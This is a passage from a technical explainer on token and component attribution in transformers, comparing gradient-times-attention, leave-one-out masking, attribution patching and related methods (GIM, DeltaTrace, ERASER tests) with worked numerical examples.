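*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula to study why chat models refuse harmless questions that contain words such as "kill". It justifies the formula with a Taylor expansion for the effect of removing one of a model's parameters. Setting a parameter to zero leaves the others unchanged, but attention weights have to add up to 1, so when masking a position sets its weight to zero, the other weights grow.

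The formula ignores this growth because its gate acts after the softmax. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduces Value Zeroing, which performs a similar operation directly. It replaces the value at position j with zeros in every head of a layer and leaves the queries, keys and weights unchanged. This removes the same term from each head's output as setting the weight to zero would. Value Zeroing then measures how much the layer's output at position i changes, whereas gradient times attention estimates the change in the loss.

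An attention mask acts before the softmax, so the weights of the remaining positions still sum to 1. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, get the same result by setting a weight to zero and rescaling the others. They rescale because the attention output would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

A first-order estimate can include the rescaling. Take one head and one reading position, and write A_k for its weight on position k and g_k for ∂L/∂A_k. Masking position j lowers A_j to zero and raises every other weight from A_k to A_k/(1 − A_j), an increase of A_j A_k/(1 − A_j). Multiplying each change by its gradient and adding the results gives

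ΔL ≈ −A_j g_j + [A_j/(1 − A_j)] · Σ_{k≠j} A_k g_k

The first term is the estimate from gradient times attention, and the second is the effect of the other weights growing. Collecting the terms in g_j simplifies this to

ΔL ≈ −[A_j/(1 − A_j)] · (g_j − Σ_k A_k g_k)

where the sum now includes position j. The bracket compares the gradient for position j with the weighted average gradient over all positions.

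For example, suppose a head has three positions with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their values are the scalars 2, −1 and 0, and the loss is minus the head's output. The output is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the loss is −0.9.

| Position | Weight | Value | Gradient | Change in loss, other weights fixed | Change in loss, other weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −2 | 1.20 | 1.65 |
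| 2 | 0.3 | −1 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Both columns of changes are exact here because the loss is linear in the weights. Position 3 adds nothing to the output, so its gradient times attention is zero. However, it still affects the loss, only by taking weight from the other positions. Masking it raises their weights to 2/3 and 1/3, which increases the output to 1 and lowers the loss by 0.10.

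Gradient times attention compares a position's value with a baseline of zeros, while masking compares it with the average of the other values. Adding 1 to all three values in the example raises the output by 1 whichever positions are visible, so the effects of masking stay at 1.65, −0.81 and −0.10. But the estimates with fixed weights become 1.80, 0 and 0.10. Position 3 now seems to help, although masking it still lowers the loss.

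The gap can be large for a position with a high weight and a value near zero. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a position with value 0 and 0.1 on one with value 2, its output is 0.2. The first position's gradient times attention is zero, but masking it raises the other weight to 1 and the output to 2. *Self-Attention Attribution* reports a similar pattern in BERT, where the separator token between sentences had large attention weights but low scores. Those scores also leave out how masking a token increases the other weights, so they don't show that masking the separator would be harmless.

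The problem remains when A_j is close to zero. Dividing by 1 − A_j then makes little difference, but the average gradient in the bracket can still be as large as g_j or larger.

The rescaled estimate takes no extra passes through the model. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient with respect to an attention logit. In the notation used here, with Z_j for the logit, it is

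∂L/∂Z_j = A_j · (g_j − Σ_k A_k g_k)

The estimated effect of masking position j is therefore −(∂L/∂Z_j)/(1 − A_j). An ordinary backward pass already computes the logit gradient, ∂L/∂Z_j. The estimate is close to zero when position j's gradient matches the average, as happens in attention self-repair.

In an early comparison, Serrano and Smith trained text classifiers on four datasets and removed items from the last attention layer in order of importance until the predicted class changed. The class often changed after fewer removals when they ranked items by gradient, or by gradient times attention, than when they ranked them by attention weight. In 10 of 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test examples.

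Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight improved only slightly on the gradient alone, and not in every case. The rescaling may partly explain this. Subtracting the average gradient from every item can change a ranking by gradient times attention, but not a ranking by gradient alone. Without the subtraction, gradient times attention may rank an item with a large weight near the top even if its gradient is below average.

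The estimate with fixed weights is suited to measuring how the content that one position takes from another affects the loss. The rescaled version is the right first-order estimate of a leave-one-out (LOO) score computed with an attention mask.

### From edges to tokens

Masking a token in every layer blocks many edges at once. To first order, the effects of several changes add up, so the estimated LOO score of token j is the sum of the rescaled estimates over every layer l, head h and reading position i:

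s(j) ≈ −Σ_l Σ_h Σ_{i≠j} [A_ij/(1 − A_ij)] · (g_ij − Σ_k A_ik g_ik)

Here A and g belong to head h of layer l. The formula leaves out the edge from position j to itself, because a masked position can't affect the prediction. Like all first-order estimates, the sum can be far from the effect of a full mask, for example when two edges carry the same information.

The sum estimates a LOO score only if its terms keep their signs. Taking absolute values measures something else, and the result depends on when they are taken. In the invented example below, two positions attend to tokens A and B in two heads of one layer. The first four rows give the estimated change in loss from blocking each edge.

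| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| reader 1, head 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| reader 1, head 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| reader 2, head 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| reader 2, head 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **sum with signs** | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| **absolute values after adding heads** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **absolute values of all edges** | 1.3 | 0.2 |

With signs kept, B helps and A slightly hurts. With absolute values, A ranks first, by a little if we add the heads before taking absolute values and by a lot if we add them after. Wang and colleagues add the heads first and report that the other order gave similar results in their experiments. This suggests that the order matters little for their data, but it doesn't show the effect of cancellation between readers or layers, because both of their versions prevent it.

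Absolute values also favour tokens near the start of a prompt. In an autoregressive model with a 1,000-token prompt, 999 later positions can attend to the first token, but only one can attend to the second-to-last. Small errors with opposite signs tend to cancel in a signed sum, but their absolute values add up. Averaging over the positions that can attend to a token removes this advantage, but it lowers the score of a token that matters to only one of them.

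Some researchers count only the attention edges into the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The resulting scores show which tokens that position attends to directly, so they miss tokens whose information reaches it through other positions.

### What an edge carries

An edge in a deep layer starts from a position's state, which earlier layers have already mixed with information from other tokens. Serrano and Smith therefore claim only to test the importance of the inputs to an attention layer, and those inputs may differ greatly from the original words.

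Suppose the full stop after "Lisbon" in the earlier prompt about Anna is a token. In an early layer it attends to "Lisbon", and in a later layer the final position attends to the full stop. The content from "Lisbon" lowers the loss by 0.8 nats, while the full stop's own content raises it by 0.3. If these are the only relevant edges and the other weights stay fixed, the later edge is estimated to lower the loss by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 nats, so the full stop seems to help even though its own content raises the loss.

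Adding up all the edges from each position gives "Lisbon" 0.8 and the full stop 0.5. Both are correct for an attention mask, because masking the full stop also blocks the information it passes on from "Lisbon". If the attention weights stayed the same, zeroing the full stop's embedding would remove only its own content and lower the loss by 0.3. Counting only the edges that lead to the final position would give the full stop 0.5 and "Lisbon" 0.

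How much of this mixing is necessary is an open design question. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) studies models in which the values in chosen layers come from the original token embeddings or the first attention layer, either alone or combined with the usual values. If a layer's values come only from the original embeddings, the value an edge carries from position j depends only on token j, though the attention weights can still depend on context.

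### Tracing scores through the layers

One way to deal with mixing is to follow the scores from layer to layer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, first combine the heads of each layer:

Ā = mean over heads of (A ⊙ ∂y/∂A)⁺

where y is the model's output for the class of interest and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. Since y is an output to explain and not a loss, a positive product here means that the edge supports the prediction. They then update a relevance matrix R, layer by layer:

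R ← R + Ā · R

R starts as the identity matrix, so each position begins with a score of 1 for its own token and 0 for the others. In a text classifier, the token scores are the row of R for the special token that the model uses for its prediction.

Suppose the model in the "Lisbon" example has one head per layer, and the two edges have scores of 0.8 and 0.5. After the second layer, the final position's row has 0.5 for the full stop and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "Lisbon". The method traces the information back to "Lisbon" but still ranks the full stop higher.

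The products are also hard to interpret as masking effects. The gradient for the early edge already includes the effect of later layers on its information, so the 0.8 is the full effect on the output. Multiplying it by the later edge's score counts part of that path again. As a result, the ranking can depend on the unit of the target. Changing from nats to bits multiplies each edge score by 1.44, so the full stop gets 0.72 and "Lisbon" gets 0.83, which reverses their order. Chefer and colleagues note that the gradients typically make the accumulated entries small. Products of two or more small entries are even smaller, so relayed information gets too little credit. Their rules for models that process text and images separately include a normalisation step that offsets this shrinkage.

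Setting negative entries to zero also hides text that hurts the prediction, as with LOO scores. *Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon et al., 2021) uses the same positive part of gradient times attention, but averages it over heads and layers instead of multiplying matrices. This avoids counting a path twice, but information relayed by the full stop still counts towards the full stop's score.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

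*Self-Attention Attribution* deals with curvature instead of mixing. It scales all the attention weights in a layer from zero up to their actual values in 20 equal steps, takes the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by the actual weight:

score_h = A_h ⊙ (1/20) · Σ_{k=1}^{20} ∂F(kA/20)/∂A_h

where F is the model's output as a function of the layer's attention weights. For BERT and a 128-token input, this took about a second on one graphics processor.

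Averaging the slope helps when the slope at the full input is unrepresentative. For the single gate on "Lisbon" described earlier, the exact score is 2.08 nats. The first-order estimate is 0.72 nats, while averaging the slope over 20 steps gives 2.02.

However, the method scales all the weights in a layer together, so its averaged scores divide up the effect of switching off all attention in the layer rather than estimating the effect of masking one token. In the toy cases with tokens A and B, suppose both gates have the same value t. The slope of the benefit with respect to A's gate is 1 − t when either token is enough (OR) and t when both are needed (AND). Both slopes average to one half as t goes from 0 to 1, so A gets its Shapley value in both cases. A gradient at the full input instead gives A's LOO scores, which are 0 for OR and 1 for AND.

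The path also passes through states that never occur in normal use. At the tenth step, for example, each position's weights add up to 0.5. Serrano and Smith rescale the weights to avoid this kind of shrinkage.

### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM, introduced by Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adapts the approach to models that generate text one token at a time. It scores token i in a layer as

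H_i = max(0, Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic)

where v_ic is component c of the token's value, w_c is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to component c of the attention output at the last position, and λ_i is a weight for the token. The method adds up these scores over a chosen number of layers.

The gradient with respect to the attention weight is Σ_c w_c v_ic, so H_i would be the positive part of gradient times attention if λ_i were the attention weight. Huang and Chan instead set λ_i to the similarity between query and key, rescaled so that the least similar token gets 0 and the most similar gets 1. They do this because the softmax concentrates weight on a few tokens and can leave little for others that carry similar information.

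After this change, the score no longer estimates the effect of removing an edge. If three tokens have attention logits of 10, 5 and 0, the softmax gives the second token a weight of 0.007, but Grad-ELLM gives it 0.5. The token can therefore get a high score even though it contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

Huang and Chan compared both versions by deleting tokens in order of their scores and recording how often the prediction changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original softmax weights did better, averaging 0.284 against 0.269 for the rescaled similarities. On Mistral-7B the two were almost equal.

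Huang and Chan's main test zeroes token embeddings at random, using the scores as probabilities, so high-scoring tokens are the most likely to be zeroed. It then measures how much the next-token distribution changes. The scores are first adjusted so that every method zeroes the same expected number of tokens. On Llama, Grad-ELLM had the highest average, 0.919, and the next best method had 0.887. This lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scored 0.55 and plain attention weights scored 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for each dataset and model using results from the same kind of test, which favours their method.

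A repeat of the test kept the attention weights fixed at their values from the original prompt. Grad-ELLM also treats the attention pattern as fixed within each layer, so this version should suit it better. But on Llama it averaged 0.500, below plain attention at 0.516 and Value Zeroing at 0.532. Grad-ELLM's advantage over Value Zeroing is speed, at 0.32 seconds per film review compared with 45.

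## How closely do gradient estimates match real masking?

Gradient estimates agree almost perfectly with real interventions in some tests and not at all in others. Part of the disagreement comes from the first-order error described earlier, and the rest arises because several popular gradient methods estimate something other than the effect of a single mask.

### Agreement on input tokens

You et al. compared four fast methods with exact leave-one-out (LOO) scores, using BERT models trained to classify short film reviews (SST) and longer ones (IMDB). They hid each token with an attention mask and measured the change in the logit of the predicted class. Unlike the cross-entropy loss, a logit doesn't flatten out as the model becomes certain, so flattening can't explain any disagreement between the fast methods and LOO.

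Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between a baseline and the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Attention rollout uses no gradients and multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. AttnLRP and CP-LRP adapt layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. AttnLRP passes part of the output's score back through the attention weights, while CP-LRP treats those weights as constants and passes everything back through the values.

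| Method | Correlation with LOO, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

The best correlation was 0.52, which means the gradient estimates account for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact scores. On the longer reviews, no method had a correlation above 0.26.

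Integrated gradients usually moves all the tokens together, so its scores divide up a joint effect, like those from the averaged attention gradients described earlier. The way You and colleagues prepared the data may also have lowered the correlations. They rescaled each set of scores to add up to 1, and if they divided by the sum, a negative sum would have reversed every sign.

AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST is more surprising, because a real attention mask changes the attention weights and CP-LRP ignores this change. You et al. attribute the result to AttnLRP's rule for the softmax, which relies on a first-order approximation. The rule also approximates a different operation from masking. It multiplies each attention logit by its gradient, which estimates the effect of setting the logit to 0, whereas an attention mask sets it to minus infinity. If the logit is −2, setting it to 0 raises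 the attention weight but masking lowers it, so the estimate can have the wrong sign. Treating the attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and later layers.

For the removal test in the table, You et al. deleted many tokens in sequence, first from the lowest score to the highest and then from the highest to the lowest, and compared the effects on the prediction. A larger difference means that the ranking better separates important tokens from unimportant ones. Exact LOO scores did slightly worse than both LRP methods on SST and much worse on IMDB. One likely reason is redundancy, since the verdict can appear several times in a long review. A method can therefore do well on removal tests without approximating LOO scores.

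Jain and Wallace (2019) had already challenged attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) followed with work on when the weights can be informative. The correlations for attention rollout suggest that combining the weights across layers doesn't make them a good substitute for masking.

### Agreement on parts of the model

Researchers have tested gradient estimates more often on model components, such as attention heads, than on inputs. For components, the estimates approximate activation patching, which uses two prompts that differ in some detail, such as a name. It replaces one component's output on the first prompt with its output on the second, then measures the change in the model's prediction.

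Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the difference between the two outputs by the gradient, as in the earlier formula for a gate with a baseline. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP* that an estimate is needed because exact patching takes a forward pass for each combination of neuron and position. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion such combinations. Attribution patching scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass.

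The accuracy of gradient estimates varies greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the estimated and exact effects of masking in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. A close match in one model is therefore weak evidence of a close match in another.

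*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two methods on connections between components and found an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the paper takes to mean that the estimates are about twice the true effects. But if the two sets of scores had the same spread, weak agreement would produce a similar slope without any consistent doubling. The slope of an ordinary best-fit line would then equal the correlation, which is about 0.52 when R² is 0.27.

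*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error of gradient estimates on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest exact effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest effects. The overall rankings were better, with Kendall rank correlations from 0.35 to 0.72. Still, one attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

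The errors also depend on the type of component. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained masks to identify which components a model needs for a task. The rankings from gradient methods that did poorly in their tests differed from the masks' rankings mainly on feed-forward blocks, not attention heads.

None of these studies compares gradient times attention with token masking, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a comparison on a current language model. CP-LRP provides the nearest evidence because it also holds the attention weights fixed, but it traces scores back through all the layers, and the evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 model. A direct test on a 200-token prompt would take only 201 forward passes and one backward pass.

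### Saturation and cancellation

Saturation means an output has levelled off, as the loss does when the model is nearly certain of the correct answer. Suppose the loss is log(1 + e^−z), where z is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of the only other answer. If masking a token reduces z from 6 to 0, the loss rises by 0.69 nats. The slope at z = 6 is −0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the rise is 0.015 nats, about 46 times too small.

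Attention weights saturate in the same way. If one of two positions has an attention logit 6 higher than the other's, its weight is 0.998. Replacing its key with one that makes the logits equal lowers the weight to 0.5, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.015. Kramár and colleagues found that this saturation made attribution patching miss many important keys and queries in Pythia-12B.

Their remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model:

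estimated change in loss = Σ_k (new A_k − old A_k) · ∂L/∂A_k

where A_k is the attention weight on position k. Doing this for every key and query takes less computation than two forward passes. The rescaled estimate for attention masks in the previous section has the same advantage, because it also uses the exact new weights.

Kramár and colleagues also describe errors from cancellation. Suppose a component raises the loss by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by just 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. To find such components, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer, and the result doesn't show whether the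 component raises or lowers the loss.

### Double counting

Gradients can also overestimate an effect when a model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues give an example with a query Q = 4X and a key K = 5X. At X = 3, Q is 12, K is 15 and their product is 180. Setting X to zero removes all 180. The gradient estimate is

3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360

because it credits X with the whole product once through the query and again through the key. The two factors shrink together, so each successive reduction in X has a smaller effect than the one before, and the slope at X = 3 is too steep for the full change.

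Saturation makes gradient estimates too small and double counting makes them too large, so no single correction factor can fix both. The errors can also change the ranking of tokens, since a token that acts through products may move above one whose effect has saturated.

### Layer normalisation

Masking a component removes its contribution and shortens the position's vector. The rescaling described earlier then enlarges what remains, which partly compensates for the loss.

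For example, suppose two components write 3 and 4 into separate dimensions of a vector. The model divides the vector by its length, 5, and outputs the sum of the normalised values, 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Removing the first component reduces the length to 4, so the second component's value rises from 0.8 to 1. The output falls by 0.4, although the first component had been contributing 0.6.

The gradient estimate is only 0.10. At the full input, a small decrease in the first component also shortens the vector, so normalisation almost offsets the lost contribution, but it offsets less of the loss over the full change. *RelP* (2025) cites normalisation as a major reason why attribution patching fails on the residual stream, the running sum of outputs that passes from layer to layer.

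The paper's method, also called RelP, multiplies the same difference in activations by a gradient from a modified backward pass that follows the principles of layer-wise relevance propagation (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, RelP matched activation patching more closely than ordinary attribution patching did in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

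### Attention self-repair

Edin and colleagues, who identified attention self-repair, illustrate it with a head that gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The values at these positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If a mask hides either of the first two positions, the softmax moves all the weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. If the mask hides both, all the weight moves to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

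The gradient with respect to the attention logit is zero for both of the first two positions, as the formula in the previous section predicts. This correctly estimates the effect of masking either position alone, which is also zero. For gradient times attention, the gradient of the output with respect to each weight is the value at that position, so each position incorrectly scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

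The two scores add up to the effect of masking both positions, but only because the third value is 0. As shown earlier, adding the same amount to every value changes these scores without changing the effect of masking.

Self-repair is common in real models. Edin and colleagues looked for cases among the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by gradient times attention. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, masking the two largest attention logits together had a clearly larger effect than the sum of the effects of masking each alone.

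Self-repair is a form of redundancy, like a fact that appears twice in a prompt. Exact masking of single positions misses it too, so unlike saturation, it isn't an error in the gradient. Edin and colleagues point out that the right score depends on the question. If a change to the input would affect several attention logits at once, their joint effect matters. Otherwise, their individual effects matter.

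### Averaging the slope and correcting for curvature

For a single component, integrated gradients addresses both saturation and double counting. If only that component moves between its two values and the path has enough points, the average slope times the total change gives the exact effect. In the saturation example, this gives 0.69. In the product example, the slope falls steadily from 120 to 0 as X falls from 3 to 0, so its average is 60 and the estimate is 3 × 60 = 180.

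This accuracy requires a separate path for every component. Zhang and Wang estimate that, with ten points per path, one task would take about 25 days on a single GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters. Moving all the components or tokens together takes ten backward passes in total, but each score is then a share of their combined effect.

Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order term:

change ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

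Here δ is the change in the component's output, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. A second backward pass gives the new term without computing all of H. In the product example, the correction changes the estimate from 360 to exactly 180. In the saturation example, it raises the estimate from 0.015 to only 0.06, because the second derivative is also tiny where the loss is flat. Dividing the change into five steps and applying the correction at each step raises the estimate to 0.63, close to the true 0.69.

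The table shows errors from four of their tests, again for the five components with the largest exact effects. In the name tasks, the model has to complete a sentence with the right person, and in the fact task it has to recall a fact.

| Model and task | Gradient only | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
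| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |

The single-step correction usually helps, but it overshoots badly on Pythia-410M, where the changes are too large for it. On the fact task, the last two methods have almost the same large error, as they do with two other models. Since the two methods handle curvature differently, their shared error may come from how the comparison was set up.

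Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component. Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for only the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. A component that feeds into a nearly linear operation may therefore still have an inaccurate gradient estimate.

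### GIM

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways without changing the model's predictions. It recomputes the attention weights after dividing their logits by 2, which makes the weights more even. It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the input, such as queries and keys, attention weights and values, or the two branches of a feed-forward block.

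A slightly altered self-repair example shows the effect of the first change most clearly. If the attention logits are 5, 5 and 0 and the values are again 1, 1 and 0, the logit gradient for either of the first two positions is 0.0017. With the more even weights it is 0.019, about 11 times larger, because the third position has more weight.

The other two changes can misestimate the effect of a real mask. In the normalisation example, treating the scaling factor as constant gives the first component a score of 0.6, but removing that component lowers the output by only 0.4. Halving is correct only when both factors depend fully on the part being removed, and Edin and colleagues call it an oversimplification.

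One test of GIM replaced the highest-scoring input tokens with spaces and measured the average fall in the model's output. With Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ, the average fall was 0.60 for GIM and 0.61 for AttnLRP, compared with 0.40 for integrated gradients and 0.39 for gradient times input. GIM had the best result on most combinations of model and dataset. The test left out methods that mask tokens directly because of the computation they need, so these results don't show how closely GIM matches LOO scores.

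GIM's more even attention weights, the change aimed at self-repair, contributed the least. On BoolQ with Gemma-2-2B, removing them lowered GIM's score from 0.59 to 0.53. Removing the fixed normalisation lowered it to 0.37, and removing the halving lowered it to 0.09. Double counting and normalisation therefore seem to do more damage than self-repair, at least on tests of this kind.

GIM also did well at finding circuits, the small sets of connections that perform a task. On a public benchmark, its average score was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching. The score measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains when only the highest-ranked connections keep their original values. A value above 1 means the circuit's preference is stronger than the full model's, so a method can raise its score by excluding connections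 that weaken that preference. On a measure that ignores the signs of the scores, GIM performed about as well as integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues add that large circuits dominate the benchmark score and that a random ranking scores about 0.25.

Zhang and Wang tested GIM against exact patching of one component at a time and found it less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the name task with GPT-2, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for the plain gradient. This is consistent with GIM's purpose, because it is designed to capture joint effects, but it makes GIM a poor choice for estimating LOO scores.

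### DeltaTrace

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slope at a single point with the slope between two points. The method runs the model on the original prompt and again with all the tokens under study replaced by end-of-text tokens. For each operation inside the model, it divides the change in output between the two runs by the change in input. A backward pass then combines these secant slopes in place of ordinary derivatives.

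In the saturation example, the secant slope is −0.69/6 = −0.115. Multiplying this by the change of −6 gives the correct rise of 0.69. For a product of two changing quantities, DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each by the average value of the other. In Edin and colleagues' example, the averages are 6 for the query and 7.5 for the key, so the estimate is 6 × 15 + 7.5 × 12 = 180. The method has similar rules for the softmax and normalisation. As a result, the token scores always add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability.

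DeltaTrace's individual scores can differ from LOO scores even though their total is exact. In the earlier OR case, its product rule gives each token its Shapley value of one half, while each token's LOO score is zero. It would give a token's exact LOO score if only that token changed between the two runs, but scoring every token this way would again take a separate run for each.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. One baseline, Perturbation, measures the effects of separate masks. The removal score in the table is the area under the curve of the response's log-probability as the highest-scoring tokens are removed, so lower is better. Recovery is the share of marked evidence that a method finds within a fixed token budget. For HotpotQA, it is instead the share of questions for which the method finds all the evidence.

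| Task | Removal, Perturbation | Removal, DeltaTrace | Recovery, Perturbation | Recovery, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find two items in a long text | 0.095 | 0.072 | 39% | 67% |
| find eight items in a long text | 0.499 | 0.429 | 1% | 14% |
| follow a ten-step chain of variables | 0.466 | 0.140 | 41% | 91% |
| combine facts (HotpotQA) | 0.133 | 0.028 | 35% | 85% |

DeltaTrace had a better removal score than perturbation on all 13 tasks, and the best of all seven methods on ten of them. FlashTrace, which traces the sources of a response backwards in several rounds, did better than DeltaTrace on the three tasks that ask for several different items.

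The removal test favours DeltaTrace because the test ends with the same fully masked input that DeltaTrace uses for its second run, whereas masking each part separately leaves the rest of the input visible. Scoring a fixed response can also miss indirect sources.

These explanations don't fully account for Perturbation's 1% recovery on the task with eight items. With a budget of 10% of the tokens, a random selection would find about 10% of the evidence. A result this far below chance suggests a problem with how the baseline masks or ranks tokens, perhaps involving the end-of-text token, so the result shouldn't count as evidence against exact masking in general.

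DeltaTrace ran about as fast as FlashTrace's fastest setting, and its extra memory use grows in proportion to text length. It is a practical way to divide up the effect of a whole passage, but Liang and colleagues didn't compare its individual scores with the effects of single masks.

### Checking an estimate

The second-order term can serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate:

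R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

If R is small, curvature has little effect on the estimate. R is 0.5 in the product example and 3 in the saturation example. With a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, the test flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about a third of those had errors that large.

Kramár and colleagues use gradient estimates only to decide what to patch first. They run exact patching on the components with the largest estimates, which removes false positives. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to look for effects that the gradient missed.

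The same procedure works for tokens. In a 1,000-token prompt, a researcher could mask the 50 highest-scoring tokens one at a time, then mask 20 random groups of the others. This takes 71 forward passes, including one on the full prompt, while masking every token individually would take 1,001. If masking a group changes the loss sharply, the gradient has missed either an important token or a set of tokens that matter together, and splitting the group into smaller ones can show which.

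## Do high scores point to the tokens a model uses?

Even when a score matches the effect of actually masking a token, the highest-scoring tokens may not be the ones the model relied on. The correct scores for a trained network are unknown, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Some tests measure how much removing high-scoring tokens hurts the model's predictions, and others insert tokens that the model has to use and check whether they score highly.

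The retraining and planted-evidence tests below do not include exact leave-one-out (LOO) scores. The method closest to LOO in several of them is LIME, which hides many random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the results, much as ContextCite does.

### Deletion tests

The simplest test removes the highest-scoring tokens together and measures how far the prediction falls. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures of this kind:

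comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

where r is the set of selected tokens, x∖r is the input without them, and m is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full input. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a review, 0.60 without the selected words, and 0.90 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 and sufficiency 0.05. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction suffers without the words. Low sufficiency means that the words are nearly enough by themselves, so lower is better despite the name.

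DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients and LIME on seven datasets, combining results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven. On FEVER, where the model judges whether a text supports a claim, comprehensiveness was 0.212 for LIME, 0.059 for gradients, 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random scores.

LIME's lead partly follows from its design, because LIME is fitted to the effects of hiding tokens and the test also hides tokens. Exact LOO scores would have an even clearer advantage in a test that removed only one token. If the score and the test used the same target and masking method, the top LOO token would by definition be the one whose removal does the most damage, so winning would only confirm that the scores were computed correctly.

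The advantage can disappear when the test removes several tokens. In the earlier prompt that mentions Lisbon twice, masking one mention lowers the answer's probability from 0.85 to 0.80, and masking both lowers it to 0.10. Suppose masking either of two other words lowers it to 0.78, and masking both lowers it to 0.71. LOO ranks these two words first, and removing them gives a comprehensiveness of 0.14, compared with 0.75 for removing the two mentions of Lisbon. The LOO scores are exact but still do badly, as they did on long reviews in You and colleagues' removal test. LIME can credit both mentions, as ContextCite does.

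Sufficiency has a different weakness. It gives a good score to any fragment that triggers the original answer. When input reduction cut the earlier question about Tesla to "did", the model's confidence rose, so the sufficiency of "did" is −0.13, better than the full question's score of 0. LIME's average sufficiency was also negative on three of the seven *ERASER* datasets. Both measures run the model on text with gaps, so unfamiliar input can affect them too.

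### Retraining without the high-scoring tokens

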